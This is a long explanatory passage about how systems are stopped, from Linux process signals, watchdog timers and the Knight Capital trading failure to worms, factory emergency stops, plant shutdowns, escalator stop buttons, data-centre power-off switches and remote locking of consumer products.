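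Windows offers a similar choice. Clicking the cross in the corner of a window sends the program a request to close, and the program can first show a prompt about unsaved changes. Ending the process from the detailed list in Task Manager skips the prompt. On both kinds of system, ordinary users can normally end only their own programs, while an administrator can end almost any.

### When SIGKILL does not work at once

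A process can survive SIGKILL for a time if it is waiting inside the kernel. Programs can't operate the hardware directly, so to read a file, for example, a program calls the kernel and waits for the result. The kernel normally acts on a signal just before it returns to the program's own code. It can cut many waits short to act sooner, but not all. Linux uses the letter D, for "uninterruptible sleep", to mark a process in a wait that can't be cut short.

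In *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes*, the Linux engineer Down (2024) explains why such waits exist. A storage device often reads and writes the computer's main memory without going through the processor. If the kernel ended the process during a transfer and gave its memory to another program, the device could overwrite that program's data. The kernel therefore keeps the process until the device reports that it has finished, which a faulty device may never do.

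Some of these waits had no such justification. Users of network storage had long complained that they couldn't kill a program that was waiting for a dead file server. In 2007 the developer Matthew Wilcox proposed a new kind of wait that only a fatal signal could end, and Torvalds (2007), who leads the development of Linux, approved the idea on the kernel's mailing list. Version 2.6.25 of the kernel added it the following year. Down found more than 500 lines mentioning killable operations in a recent kernel version.

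The change did not cover every case. In 2009 a user asked on the same list how to kill a process that had hung on a network file system. The kernel developer Zijlstra (2009), in *Re: stuck process in D state*, answered "You can't". The process could continue only when the data it was waiting for became available. Down gives a more recent example, in which an administrator freezes a file system to take a snapshot. A process that then tries to change a file there can survive SIGKILL until the administrator unfreezes the file system.

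On most Linux systems, a program called systemd starts and stops background services. To stop a service, it typically sends SIGTERM, waits for a set time and then sends SIGKILL. If a process remains, systemd marks the service as failed and leaves the next step to the administrator. Restarting the machine is a last resort because it interrupts every other program and, as Down points out, may hide a fault in a driver. Starting a new copy of the program while the stuck one remains can be unsafe if both use the same resources.

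### Restarts, copies and queues

Ending a process may not stop a program for long, because many servers run their programs under a *supervisor*, which restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. Systemd can do this on one machine, and Kubernetes does it across many. An administrator tells Kubernetes how many copies of a program to run, and Kubernetes replaces any copy that disappears, whether it crashed or somebody killed it. To run fewer copies, the administrator has to lower the number.

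Suppose a utility company is emailing 30,000 customers about overdue bills and the amounts are wrong. A scheduled task has put one job per customer in a queue. Three worker programs take jobs from the queue, and each sends 100 emails a minute. An employee notices the mistake after 20 minutes, when 6,000 emails have gone out.

| What the employee does | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Kills one worker | That worker, for a few seconds | The other two workers, and soon a replacement |
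| Tells the supervisor to run no workers | All three workers | The jobs wait in the queue, and any new worker will resume sending |
| Empties the queue | The emails still waiting | The workers stay ready, and the scheduled task may add more jobs tomorrow |
| Cancels the workers' password for the mail service | All new emails through that account, even from a copy that everyone has forgotten | The workers keep trying and failing |

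The password reaches the most copies because the employee doesn't need to know where each one is running. Killing workers abruptly can cause duplicate emails, because many queues give a job to another worker if the first dies after sending the email but before marking the job as done. The 6,000 customers who already have the wrong bill need a correction whichever measure the employee chooses.

### Watchdog timers

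A *watchdog timer* automatically restarts or stops a system that has frozen. The simplest kind is a circuit that counts down from, say, ten seconds. Working software resets the count every second or so. If the software freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the machine or puts it into a safe state. Engineers build these timers into routers, car electronics and spacecraft, where there may be nobody on hand to press a button.

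A watchdog timer can stop a program that freezes, because the missing reset triggers the stop. A watchdog with its own clock is also largely independent of the software it monitors. Systemd provides a software watchdog that requires a service to report at a fixed interval, and it can end and restart the service if a report is late.

The watchdog's interval needs to be long enough that it doesn't restart a healthy machine that is merely busy, but short enough to restart a faulty one before it does damage. If an automatic clock routine resets the count, the resets may continue after the main program has frozen, so a safer design resets it only after each important task has shown progress. Restarting doesn't help when a fault recurs at every start, so many supervisors stop restarting the program after a set number of attempts.

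A basic watchdog detects only missing reports. A program that is quickly and reliably doing the wrong thing will reset the count on time.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept running. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

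The program, called SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and divided them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when the child orders had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if anything activated it.

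In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On July 27 technicians began copying the new code to a few servers at a time, and one technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

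The first warnings were automatic emails that one of Knight's internal systems began sending to staff at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server started rapidly sending child orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Because the account collected positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where this one was coming from. Technicians searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market.

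In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to an earlier version is a common response to a bad update and often helps. But the incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, those seven servers began running Power Peg too, as the eighth already was. The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss resulted from removing the code.

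Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades per second. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted, so at an even rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

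In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system from the market. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk depended on people watching a screen. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group at Knight did have an automatic shutdown, which stopped certain strategies if their losses passed a limit.

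Disconnecting SMARS would also have interrupted legitimate orders, since it handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. Somebody needed the authority to accept that interruption before anyone had found the cause. Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not review its controls more broadly.

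### Stop controls in the trading rules

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010. The first compliance date was July 14, 2011, more than a year before Knight's loss. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The SEC's final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and to catch erroneous orders, such as duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over these controls, with limited exceptions, so a customer trading through the broker can't simply switch them off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls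 comply with the rule.

These controls work before an order reaches the market, so nobody has to notice a problem and press a button. In Knight's case, the SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. An automatic limit on the difference could have stopped the excess orders within seconds.

The EU also requires an emergency stop, which Article 12 of its 2017 rules for algorithmic trading firms calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty algorithm while the others continue.

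The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button connected to every system, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. If a firm installs a master button, ESMA expects it to have gradual procedures as well, because withdrawing everything at once could disrupt the market.

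The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue must be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

Both kill functions apply only to orders that have not yet been executed. Most of the damage at Knight came from completed trades, and cancelling the waiting orders would not by itself have stopped SMARS from sending more. The EU rules address these further orders with separate limits. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to set "hard blocks" that traders cannot override on their own, and to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops. SMARS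 lacked a working check of this kind when it ran Power Peg.

Many firms buy their trading algorithms from outside suppliers. ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help.

### Programs that copy themselves

Knight owned all eight servers and could disconnect them. A *worm* is a program that copies itself to other computers over a network. Because its copies run on machines belonging to thousands of people, even its author may not be able to stop them.

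On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first worms to spread widely on the internet. It spread by exploiting flaws in common Unix programs and guessing users' passwords. According to a rough estimate at the time, it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. The worm slowed many machines until they were unusable, though it did not destroy files.

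The Morris worm slowed computers because several copies could run on the same machine. A new copy checked whether another was already there, and if so, one of the two would usually quit. An administrator could have exploited this check with a decoy program that imitated the worm. Morris had anticipated this and made one copy in seven skip the check and keep running. The copies accumulated much faster than he had expected.

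Morris had not built in a command to stop the worm. At his request, a friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to block it, but network disruption delayed the message until it was of little use. Administrators could clear the worm by restarting a machine, but another infected machine would soon reinfect it. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day, but administrators had to install them at each site. Sites that had disconnected from the network to protect themselves could not receive the fixes by email.

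The WannaCry worm could be stopped centrally, though apparently its creators did not intend others to do so. It spread on May 12, 2017, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier for supported versions. It encrypted the files on each computer it infected and displayed a ransom demand. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

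Each copy of the WannaCry worm first tried to contact a web address with a long, meaningless domain name. If a server answered, the copy quit. Otherwise, it spread and encrypted the computer's files. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the name in the worm's code on the day of the outbreak. Nobody owned the domain, so he registered it that afternoon for about $10, intending to count the infected computers. Once his server answered, new copies began to quit and the outbreak slowed sharply, though Hutchins learned only afterwards that he had stopped it.

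It is uncertain why the worm's creators included the check. A common explanation is that it was meant to help the worm avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a closed test environment that imitates the internet and answers requests for any address, even one that doesn't exist. An answer from an unregistered domain would have suggested that the worm was running in such an environment.

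The domain cost little but could stop the worm on an enormous number of machines, and Hutchins did not have to find any of them. But it worked only if each copy of the worm checked the domain and stopped when the domain responded. The domain also had to stay online, and attackers soon tried to overwhelm it with traffic. If they had succeeded, the worm could have resumed.

Registering the domain did not decrypt any files or repair the flaw in Windows. The worm could still spread from computers that could not reach the domain, such as those on closed networks or those whose security software blocked it as malicious. British officials had to advise organisations not to block the domain. Within days, researchers found versions of the worm with a different domain or no check at all. In August 2018 a WannaCry variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, where some machines still lacked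 Microsoft's fix.

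## Emergency stops in factories, plants, railways and data centres

Factories put a large red stop button within reach of the people who work near dangerous machines. Someone whose sleeve has caught in a lathe has no time to try one command after another, as an administrator can with a stuck program.

ISO requires that a single action trigger the emergency stop and that the stop override other functions. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not start it again. Otherwise, a colleague who released the button too early could restart a lathe while a worker was still freeing a caught sleeve. The stop must not disable functions that protect people, such as fire suppression, so some parts may need to keep their power. For instance, a magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it, and the piece could fly across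 the room if the button switched off the magnet.

Under the same standard, the designer works out the effects of a stop in advance, so nobody should have to consider them before pressing the button. Knight Capital's staff had to weigh those effects during a fault.

Machine builders are not allowed to fit an emergency stop in place of guards and other safeguards. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, ranks the button below them because it depends on a person to press it. The button also doesn't protect people from a machine that starts unexpectedly. CDC's *An Elevator Mechanic Helper Died When He Was Crushed in an Escalator* describes a repair during which a worker dropped a control box. The jolt closed a relay, and the escalator started and crushed his colleague. An officer who heard the scream ran to the emergency stop but was too late. Maintenance workers guard against this by cutting the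 power and padlocking the switch before they start work.

### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

| Category | Power to the motors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | A small conveyor belt, which friction soon stops |
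| 1 | On while the machine slows down, then cut | A mill that rolls cold sheet metal under tension |
| 2 | On throughout | A machine that an operator is moving in short steps while setting it up |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and categories 1 and 2 as controlled stops. After a category 0 stop, a spinning motor coasts until friction or a mechanical brake halts it, according to Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*. In category 2, the drive keeps monitoring the motor's position while the motor is at a standstill.

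Cutting a machine's power immediately is not always the safest way to stop it. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains that a category 1 stop lets a rolling mill reduce the tension in the metal gradually. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, would leave the sheet under tension, and it might snap. In a fire, however, the article recommends category 0, because people need to get out immediately.

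A robot arm can stop in any of the three ways. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path and loses power once it has stopped. Parts can still move after the power is cut. Leuze points out that a vertical part without a brake can drop under its own weight once it loses the air supply that held it up.

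An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a control fault could set the machine moving again while someone's hand is inside it.

### Wiring faults and dead man's switches

Emergency stop buttons use fail-safe wiring that stops the machine if a wire breaks, but this doesn't catch every fault. Two damaged wires may touch and let the current bypass the button. A surge may also weld a contact shut, so the buttons have a rigid mechanical link that forces the contacts apart.

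Redundancy deals with many of the remaining faults. On a machine with two stop circuits, one press opens both, and either can cut the power by itself. A monitoring relay compares them. If only one circuit opens, the machine still stops, but the relay blocks a restart until someone repairs the other. Without this comparison, the first fault could go unnoticed until a second one disabled the stop. Two circuits help less when a single cause disables both, such as water in the cabinet or an electrician making the same mistake on each.

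A *dead man's switch* lets a machine run only while the operator holds it, so the machine stops if they faint or fall. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a version for people who program a robot while standing within its reach. The American robot standard requires a grip with three positions. The robot moves only while the programmer holds the grip in the middle position. It stops if they let go, and also if they squeeze harder, because a frightened person may clench their hand. As a further precaution, the robot moves at less than 250 millimetres a second during this work.

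Some dead man's switches can't detect that the operator has lost consciousness. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, in Australia, had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his legs apparently kept the safety pedal in its running position. The train took a bend much too fast and derailed, and seven people died, including the driver. Many trains now have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver responds at regular intervals. It works like a watchdog timer, except that the driver resets the count.

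### How likely a stop is to work

Fail-safe wiring turns many faults into harmless stops, but other faults stay hidden until someone needs the stop. In a chemical plant, for example, a shutdown valve may stand open for years. If it rusts in that position, nobody will notice until it has to close. Engineers call each occasion when the valve has to close a demand, and they rate a seldom-used stop by its average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg. For a single channel, meaning one chain of parts with no backup, a simple approximation is:

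PFDavg ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, and T is the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the probability that the valve has a hidden fault is close to zero. It then rises almost steadily to about λ × T just before the next test. Since a demand may come at any time in between, the formula uses the average probability, which is half that value.

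Suppose the valve has a hidden failure rate of 2 per million hours, or about one failure in 57 years. If it is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088. Safety standards group these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels* (SIL), each ten times stricter than the one below.

| Time between tests | PFDavg | Demands on which the stop fails | Level |
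|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0088 | About 1 in 114 | SIL 2 (0.001 to 0.01) |
| 5 years | 0.044 | About 1 in 23 | SIL 1 (0.01 to 0.1) |

The same valve therefore falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1 if the plant tests it less often than every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. A plant can't claim a level on this figure alone, because the standards also restrict the choice of hardware and how engineers design the system.

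A second valve in the same pipe lowers PFDavg considerably, since either valve can stop the flow. If the two fail independently, PFDavg is approximately (λ × T)² ÷ 3, or 0.0001 with yearly tests. But a shared cause, such as corrosive liquid, can disable both. If 5% of the failures affect both valves, those failures add 0.05 × 0.0088, or 0.00044. The total is about 0.0005, most of it from the shared cause, so a third identical valve would help very little.

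Extra channels also increase the number of false alarms. If either of two sensors can shut a plant down, a fault in either can stop it needlessly. Many plants therefore install three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect a problem.

The formula assumes that every test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. It also leaves out the person who has to press the button.

### When nobody presses, or somebody presses for no reason

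Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on surveillance video and American news reports, more than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes. Two briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

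Reports conflict on when anybody called for help. Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services by 5:21, while Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports a 911 call about 18 minutes after the fall. The station's inspector had started work at 4:45 and was going through the opening checks.

Perez notes that the button was marked and close to the people passing by. The two who pulled at McCluskey were willing to act, so indifference can't explain why they didn't press it. They may not have seen the button, or may not have known they could use it, and the video doesn't show which.

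The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. On July 31 the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead pressed the emergency stop and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez reports that about two minutes passed before the stop. An MBTA spokesperson says in Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) that any member of the public can press the red button at the top or bottom of an escalator.

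The campaign may have helped, but one rescue isn't enough to show that it did. According to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), passers-by had also stopped an escalator in June, when it trapped a person by their loose clothing. That person was unhurt.

Washington's transit authority once kept its escalators' emergency stop buttons inconspicuous because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In an ordinary stop, the escalators slowed gently to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), but the emergency stop was abrupt. A gentler emergency stop would throw fewer riders off balance but would drag trapped clothing further.

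Staff can reduce the delay if they are close enough. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a passenger who tripped and fell face first while reading and walking up a moving escalator. Security staff at the bottom quickly turned it off.

London relies on fines for anyone who stops an escalator when there is no emergency, but a crowd may hide the person who pressed the button. In *Holzhauer v. Saks*, a 1997 case that Perez cites, a Maryland court refused to infer that a department store was at fault when its escalator stopped suddenly, because any customer could have stopped it. A transparent cover that sounds an alarm when lifted is a reasonable compromise. It leaves the button visible and draws attention to whoever reaches for it, though it delays the stop by a second or two.

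### Stopping a plant in sequence

In a chemical plant, the order in which equipment shuts down matters. Suppose a reactor combines two liquids that give off heat as they react. One pump feeds in the second liquid, another circulates cooling water, and a stirrer spreads the heat. If someone cuts all the power, the feed stops, but so do the stirrer and the cooling. The liquids already in the reactor keep reacting, and the heat may raise the pressure enough to burst the vessel. A safe shutdown stops the feed first, keeps the stirrer and cooling running until the reaction dies down, and then stops them.

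The plant's designers work out this order in advance and add several layers of protection. Operators respond to the first alarms. If a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit, a *safety instrumented system* of sensors, controllers and valves shuts the process down automatically. Relief valves and containment walls limit the damage if the shutdown fails.

The valves in a shutdown system are often fail-safe, but the safe position depends on the valve. When power fails, a spring should close the feed valve, while the cooling-water valve should open. Perez notes that most plants' shutdown systems are designed to act when they lose power, although the main standard doesn't require this.

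Recognising that a chemical plant needs to be stopped takes more expertise than seeing that a person is caught in an escalator. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014, alarms warned of high pressure. The operators blamed the pressure on a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes and did not realise that methyl mercaptan, a toxic liquid, was causing it. The chemical escaped and killed four workers.

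US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", so the decision can rest with someone who is not at the scene. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown. The qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one.

The automatic layer also depends on software, which attackers can target. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Its makers built it to reprogram the safety controllers, the computers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which the attackers apparently did not intend, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the attack.

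The plant's fail-safe design worked only because the attack caused a fault. Altered controllers that kept running normally could have failed to act in an emergency, with no warning to the operators. A reliability figure like 0.0088 doesn't cover this risk, because it is based on random failures and an attacker can disable every channel at once. Spring-loaded relief valves have no software to alter, so they remain a useful last layer of protection. In 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it linked to Triton, though no court has ruled on who was responsible.

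### Stopping one train among many

A stopped train can endanger the train behind it. A fast train may need a mile or more to stop, so its driver can't rely on seeing a stopped train in time. Railways therefore divide the line into sections, and signals normally let only one train into each section at a time.

Before radio, a crew whose train had stalled had to protect it on foot. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, the guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile unless he reached a signal box first. He clipped small explosive charges to the rail at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of a mile. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed, he had to treat the absence as a danger signal, so the rule was fail-safe even though it depended on people.

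Faster trains needed more distance to stop, so the guard's walk became too long. Crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across the rails. The signalling system passes a current through the rails and detects a train when its wheels connect one rail to the other. The wire makes the same connection, so the signals behind the stalled train automatically change to danger.

Passengers have less direct control. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who chooses whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. In a fire, continuing to a platform can be much safer than stopping in a tunnel, but passengers may think the alarm has failed.

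In 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers left a train that was partly in a tunnel. Investigators suggested that the Underground might not have applied the lessons from Holland Park. In both cases the alarm worked, but the passengers didn't know the crew had received it.

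Railways also face needless use of alarms, which can delay many trains on a busy line. The English operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, with more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

### The red button in a data centre

Many data centres have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, which cuts the electricity to a whole computer room. It mainly protects firefighters, who might otherwise have to spray water near live equipment. The EPO circuit has to disconnect the room from the mains and also from the data centre's batteries and generators, which take over when the mains fails.

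In the United States, the rules come from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt in different editions. A room wired under this article needs a way to disconnect all its electronic equipment, or all the equipment in one fire-separated zone. It also needs a way to disconnect the room's dedicated air conditioning and close the fire and smoke dampers. A single control may do both. Older editions put the controls at the main exit doors. Since 2011 the code has allowed other approved locations if authorised staff and firefighters can easily reach them in a fire.

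An emergency power-off (EPO) button beside a data centre exit is easy to find in an emergency, but people can also press it by mistake. Visitors take it for the door release, people knock it with trolleys, and contractors trigger its circuit while working on the wiring. In January 2005 the blogging site LiveJournal went down after somebody pressed the EPO button at the data centre that housed its servers. Restoring the power took less time than checking and repairing the databases afterwards, and the site was out of service for about a day.

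Data centre operators dislike the emergency power off (EPO) button because it bypasses the protection against power failure that they have paid for. A room may have two power feeds, each with its own batteries and generators, so that no single fault stops the servers. But the EPO circuit connects to both feeds, so one press of the button, or one fault in its wiring, can disable them together.

For this reason, many EPO circuits carry current only when someone presses the button, unlike the fail-safe wiring of a factory button. A broken wire therefore doesn't black out the room, but it disables the button without any visible sign, so staff need to test it. Testing can itself cause an outage if they forget to isolate the circuit first.

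The code allows covers and other measures against accidental presses. Article 645 is optional, and relaxes some wiring rules, for example on cables under a raised floor, in return for the disconnects and other precautions. One way to avoid having an EPO button is therefore to follow the code's general wiring rules instead, although local officials may still ask for one.

The second way, which the code added in 2011, is an exemption for "critical operations data systems", such as those for public safety or national security. The operator must have an approved procedure for cutting the power, smoke detection, suitable fire suppression and qualified staff available at all times to meet the firefighters. Those staff can still shut the room down, but doing so takes longer than pressing a button. With or without a button, a shutdown affects only that room or zone, not copies of an AI service elsewhere.

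## Remote shutdown by someone other than the user

Emergency stops in a factory or a data centre are for people standing near them. A company can shut down a product remotely from another continent, years after selling it, and the user may find out only when the product won't start.

### Four ways to stop a product from a distance

A company can revoke a customer's *licence* or account. People who buy an e-book, film or program online usually get a licence to use it, which the seller records in their account. If the seller cancels the licence, its servers stop supplying the file or the key that opens it, and the device may delete its copy the next time it connects. A copy on a device that stays offline usually keeps working.

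In a *check-in* design, the device contacts the company's server at intervals for permission to keep running. The company can stop the device by refusing permission. The device also stops if it has no network connection when its permission runs out, even if nobody has ordered a shutdown. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its Xbox One games console would have to connect at least once every 24 hours. People with poor connections objected, and Microsoft dropped the requirement two weeks later.

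A *locking command* is a message that makes the device disable itself. The device can't receive it without a network connection. The company's server can hold the command until the device reconnects, but a thief can prevent that indefinitely by removing the SIM card or keeping the device in a Faraday bag.

Finally, a company can withdraw a server that a product depends on. A voice-controlled speaker, for example, may send recordings to the maker's servers, which work out what the user wants. If the maker switches those servers off, the speaker loses voice control, though the speaker itself hasn't changed. A broken home connection has the same effect until someone repairs it. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 was this kind of shutdown.

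Designers of a check-in system have to decide how long the device may run without contact. Suppose a tractor checks in every night and can run for 30 days after its last successful check. If the local mobile mast fails, the farmer can keep using the tractor for about a month. A thief who removes the antenna the night he steals the tractor can use it for just as long, because the tractor can't distinguish a missing antenna from a broken mast. A three-day limit would disable a stolen tractor much sooner, but it could also disable the farmer's tractor during an outage over a long weekend.

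### Who held the switch and who bore the cost

| Case | Who could order the stop | What stopped the product | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle books, 2009 | Amazon | Revoked licence and deletion | Readers, and then Amazon |
| Phone theft locks, since 2013 | The phone's owner, through the maker's servers | Locking command and a check at activation | Thieves, and some honest buyers of used phones |
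| Starter interrupts in financed cars | The lender or dealer | Locking command | Borrowers |
| Revolv home hub, 2016 | Nest, which had bought the maker | Withdrawn server | Owners, until they got refunds |
| Farm machines from Ukraine, 2022 | Apparently the dealer or maker | Locking command | The thieves, though the dealer still lost the machines |
| Newag trains in Poland | Disputed | Conditions in the trains' own software | The operator, the repair firm and passengers |

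In July 2009 Amazon learned that a publisher had been selling George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* in the Kindle store without the rights. According to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?*, readers noticed on July 16 that their copies had disappeared, and Amazon then emailed them about the deletion and a refund. The refund was $0.99, according to InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000*.

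One reader, the high school student Justin Gawronski, still had his notes for a summer assignment but could no longer open the passages they referred to. He and another reader sued Amazon. AFP's *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009) reports that Amazon had deleted the books from fewer than 2,000 Kindles. Amazon agreed to restore the books with the notes and to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $150,000, part of which would go to charity. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

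Amazon kept the ability to delete Kindle books remotely but accepted limits on when it could do so. According to *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009), the settlement lets Amazon delete a work from a device in the United States if the reader consents, asks for a refund or fails to pay, or if a court or regulator orders it. There is also an exception for harmful code. Under these terms, Orwell's rights holders could still have had copies deleted, but only with a court order.

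A *starter interrupt* is a device that a dealer or lender wires into a car's ignition circuit. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender sends a command over the mobile network and the car won't start. The device normally can't stop an engine that is already running. By 2014 about two million American cars had one, mostly cars owned by people with poor credit. Lenders argue that the device lets them lend to people they would otherwise turn down. Borrowers have described being unable to take a sick child to hospital when only days behind on a payment. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, sued the loan servicer USASF, alleging among other things that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times.

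The Revolv hub cost about $300 and controlled lights, locks and other household devices. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought Revolv in 2014, stopped selling the hub and shut down its servers in May 2016. The hubs then stopped working, although their owners owed nothing and Revolv had advertised a lifetime subscription. The Federal Trade Commission investigated whether this was unfair to consumers and closed the case without action, partly because Nest was offering full refunds.

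In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. They moved some to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. According to press reports, the dealer could track the machines by GPS, and someone had locked them remotely so they wouldn't start. The thieves were reportedly looking for experts to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

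In 2022 several trains belonging to a Polish regional operator, Lower Silesian Railways, would not start after being serviced, though no one had sent them a command over a network. The workshop that serviced them, SPS, had won the maintenance contract over the trains' maker, Newag. When SPS could not find a fault, it hired three members of the hacking group Dragon Sector to examine the software.

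In December 2023 the researchers disclosed that several conditions could lock a train. One locked a train that had stood for about ten days at the coordinates of certain workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. An undocumented sequence of button presses in the cab could unlock it. Newag denies having put the locks there, has suggested that hackers may have done so, and has sued the researchers. Disconnecting a train from the network would not have prevented such a lock, because whoever wrote the conditions had already decided when it would lock. The locks left the operator with fewer trains to run, and SPS faced penalties for returning them late.

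### Theft locks and the fall in phone theft

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It ties an iPhone to its owner's Apple account, and the owner can send a command to lock the phone if it goes missing. A thief can block the command by keeping the phone offline. But a thief who erases the phone to resell it must reactivate it over the network, and Apple's server requires the owner's password.

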